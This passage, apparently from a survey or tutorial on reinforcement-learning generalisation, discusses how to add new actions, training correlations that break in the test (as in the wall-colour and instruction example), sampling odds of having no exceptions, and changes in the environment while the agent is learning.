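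A designer can also fit new actions into the contextual model by including every future action from the start and making some of them do nothing during training. The cart would then have a brake button that has no effect until the test, which counts as dynamics variation. This is harder in one respect than adding a new button at test time, because an agent that has pressed the button many times in training has to unlearn that it is useless.

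### Factors that go together in training but not in the test

Two factors that are linked in training may be independent in the test. Suppose an agent has to enter the left or right room according to a written instruction, and the walls are green or gray. In 95% of the training levels, green walls go with "left" and gray walls with "right". An agent that follows the color instead of the instruction will succeed in 95% of the training levels. In the test, it will succeed in 50% of the levels if color and instruction are independent, and in 5% if the link is reversed. An agent that follows the instruction will succeed in every level.

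All four pairings of color and instruction occur in training, so the test involves no new combinations or extrapolation, only different frequencies. The table's columns classify a test by which contexts occurred in training, not how often, so they cannot describe this test. Wibowo and colleagues' definition does cover it, because the distribution of starting states has changed.

If the link holds in every training level, the same test presents a new combination, because the training set contains none of the unusual pairings. With a limited number of levels, chance can decide which case applies. If 1% of all levels break the link and the agent trains on 200 random levels, the probability that none of them breaks it is $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$. Two runs of the same protocol could therefore differ in whether the agent had a reason to read the instruction during training.

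An experimenter who controls both factors can avoid this uncertainty by setting the number of exceptions in the training set, and can then vary that number to measure how many an agent needs. For example, Langosco and colleagues displaced the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels. With a seed-generated environment, the experimenter first has to find out which factors are linked, and some links may be unintended, like the one between road lanes and water lanes in Procgen's Leaper.

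### Changes while the agent is learning

The table also covers only changes between training and test. Wibowo and colleagues combine five sources of change with three timings (between training and test, during learning, or both), which gives 15 types of shift even if only one source changes at a time. They found no earlier study that changed each of the five sources separately, in one environment, while the agent was still learning, so they built their grid world to do this.

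Kirk and colleagues also found too few good benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, in which the environment keeps changing and the agent has to keep adapting. They recommend designing new ones that can also serve as zero-shot tests. An experimenter could run the zero-shot test on a frozen copy of the agent after each change while the original continues to learn.
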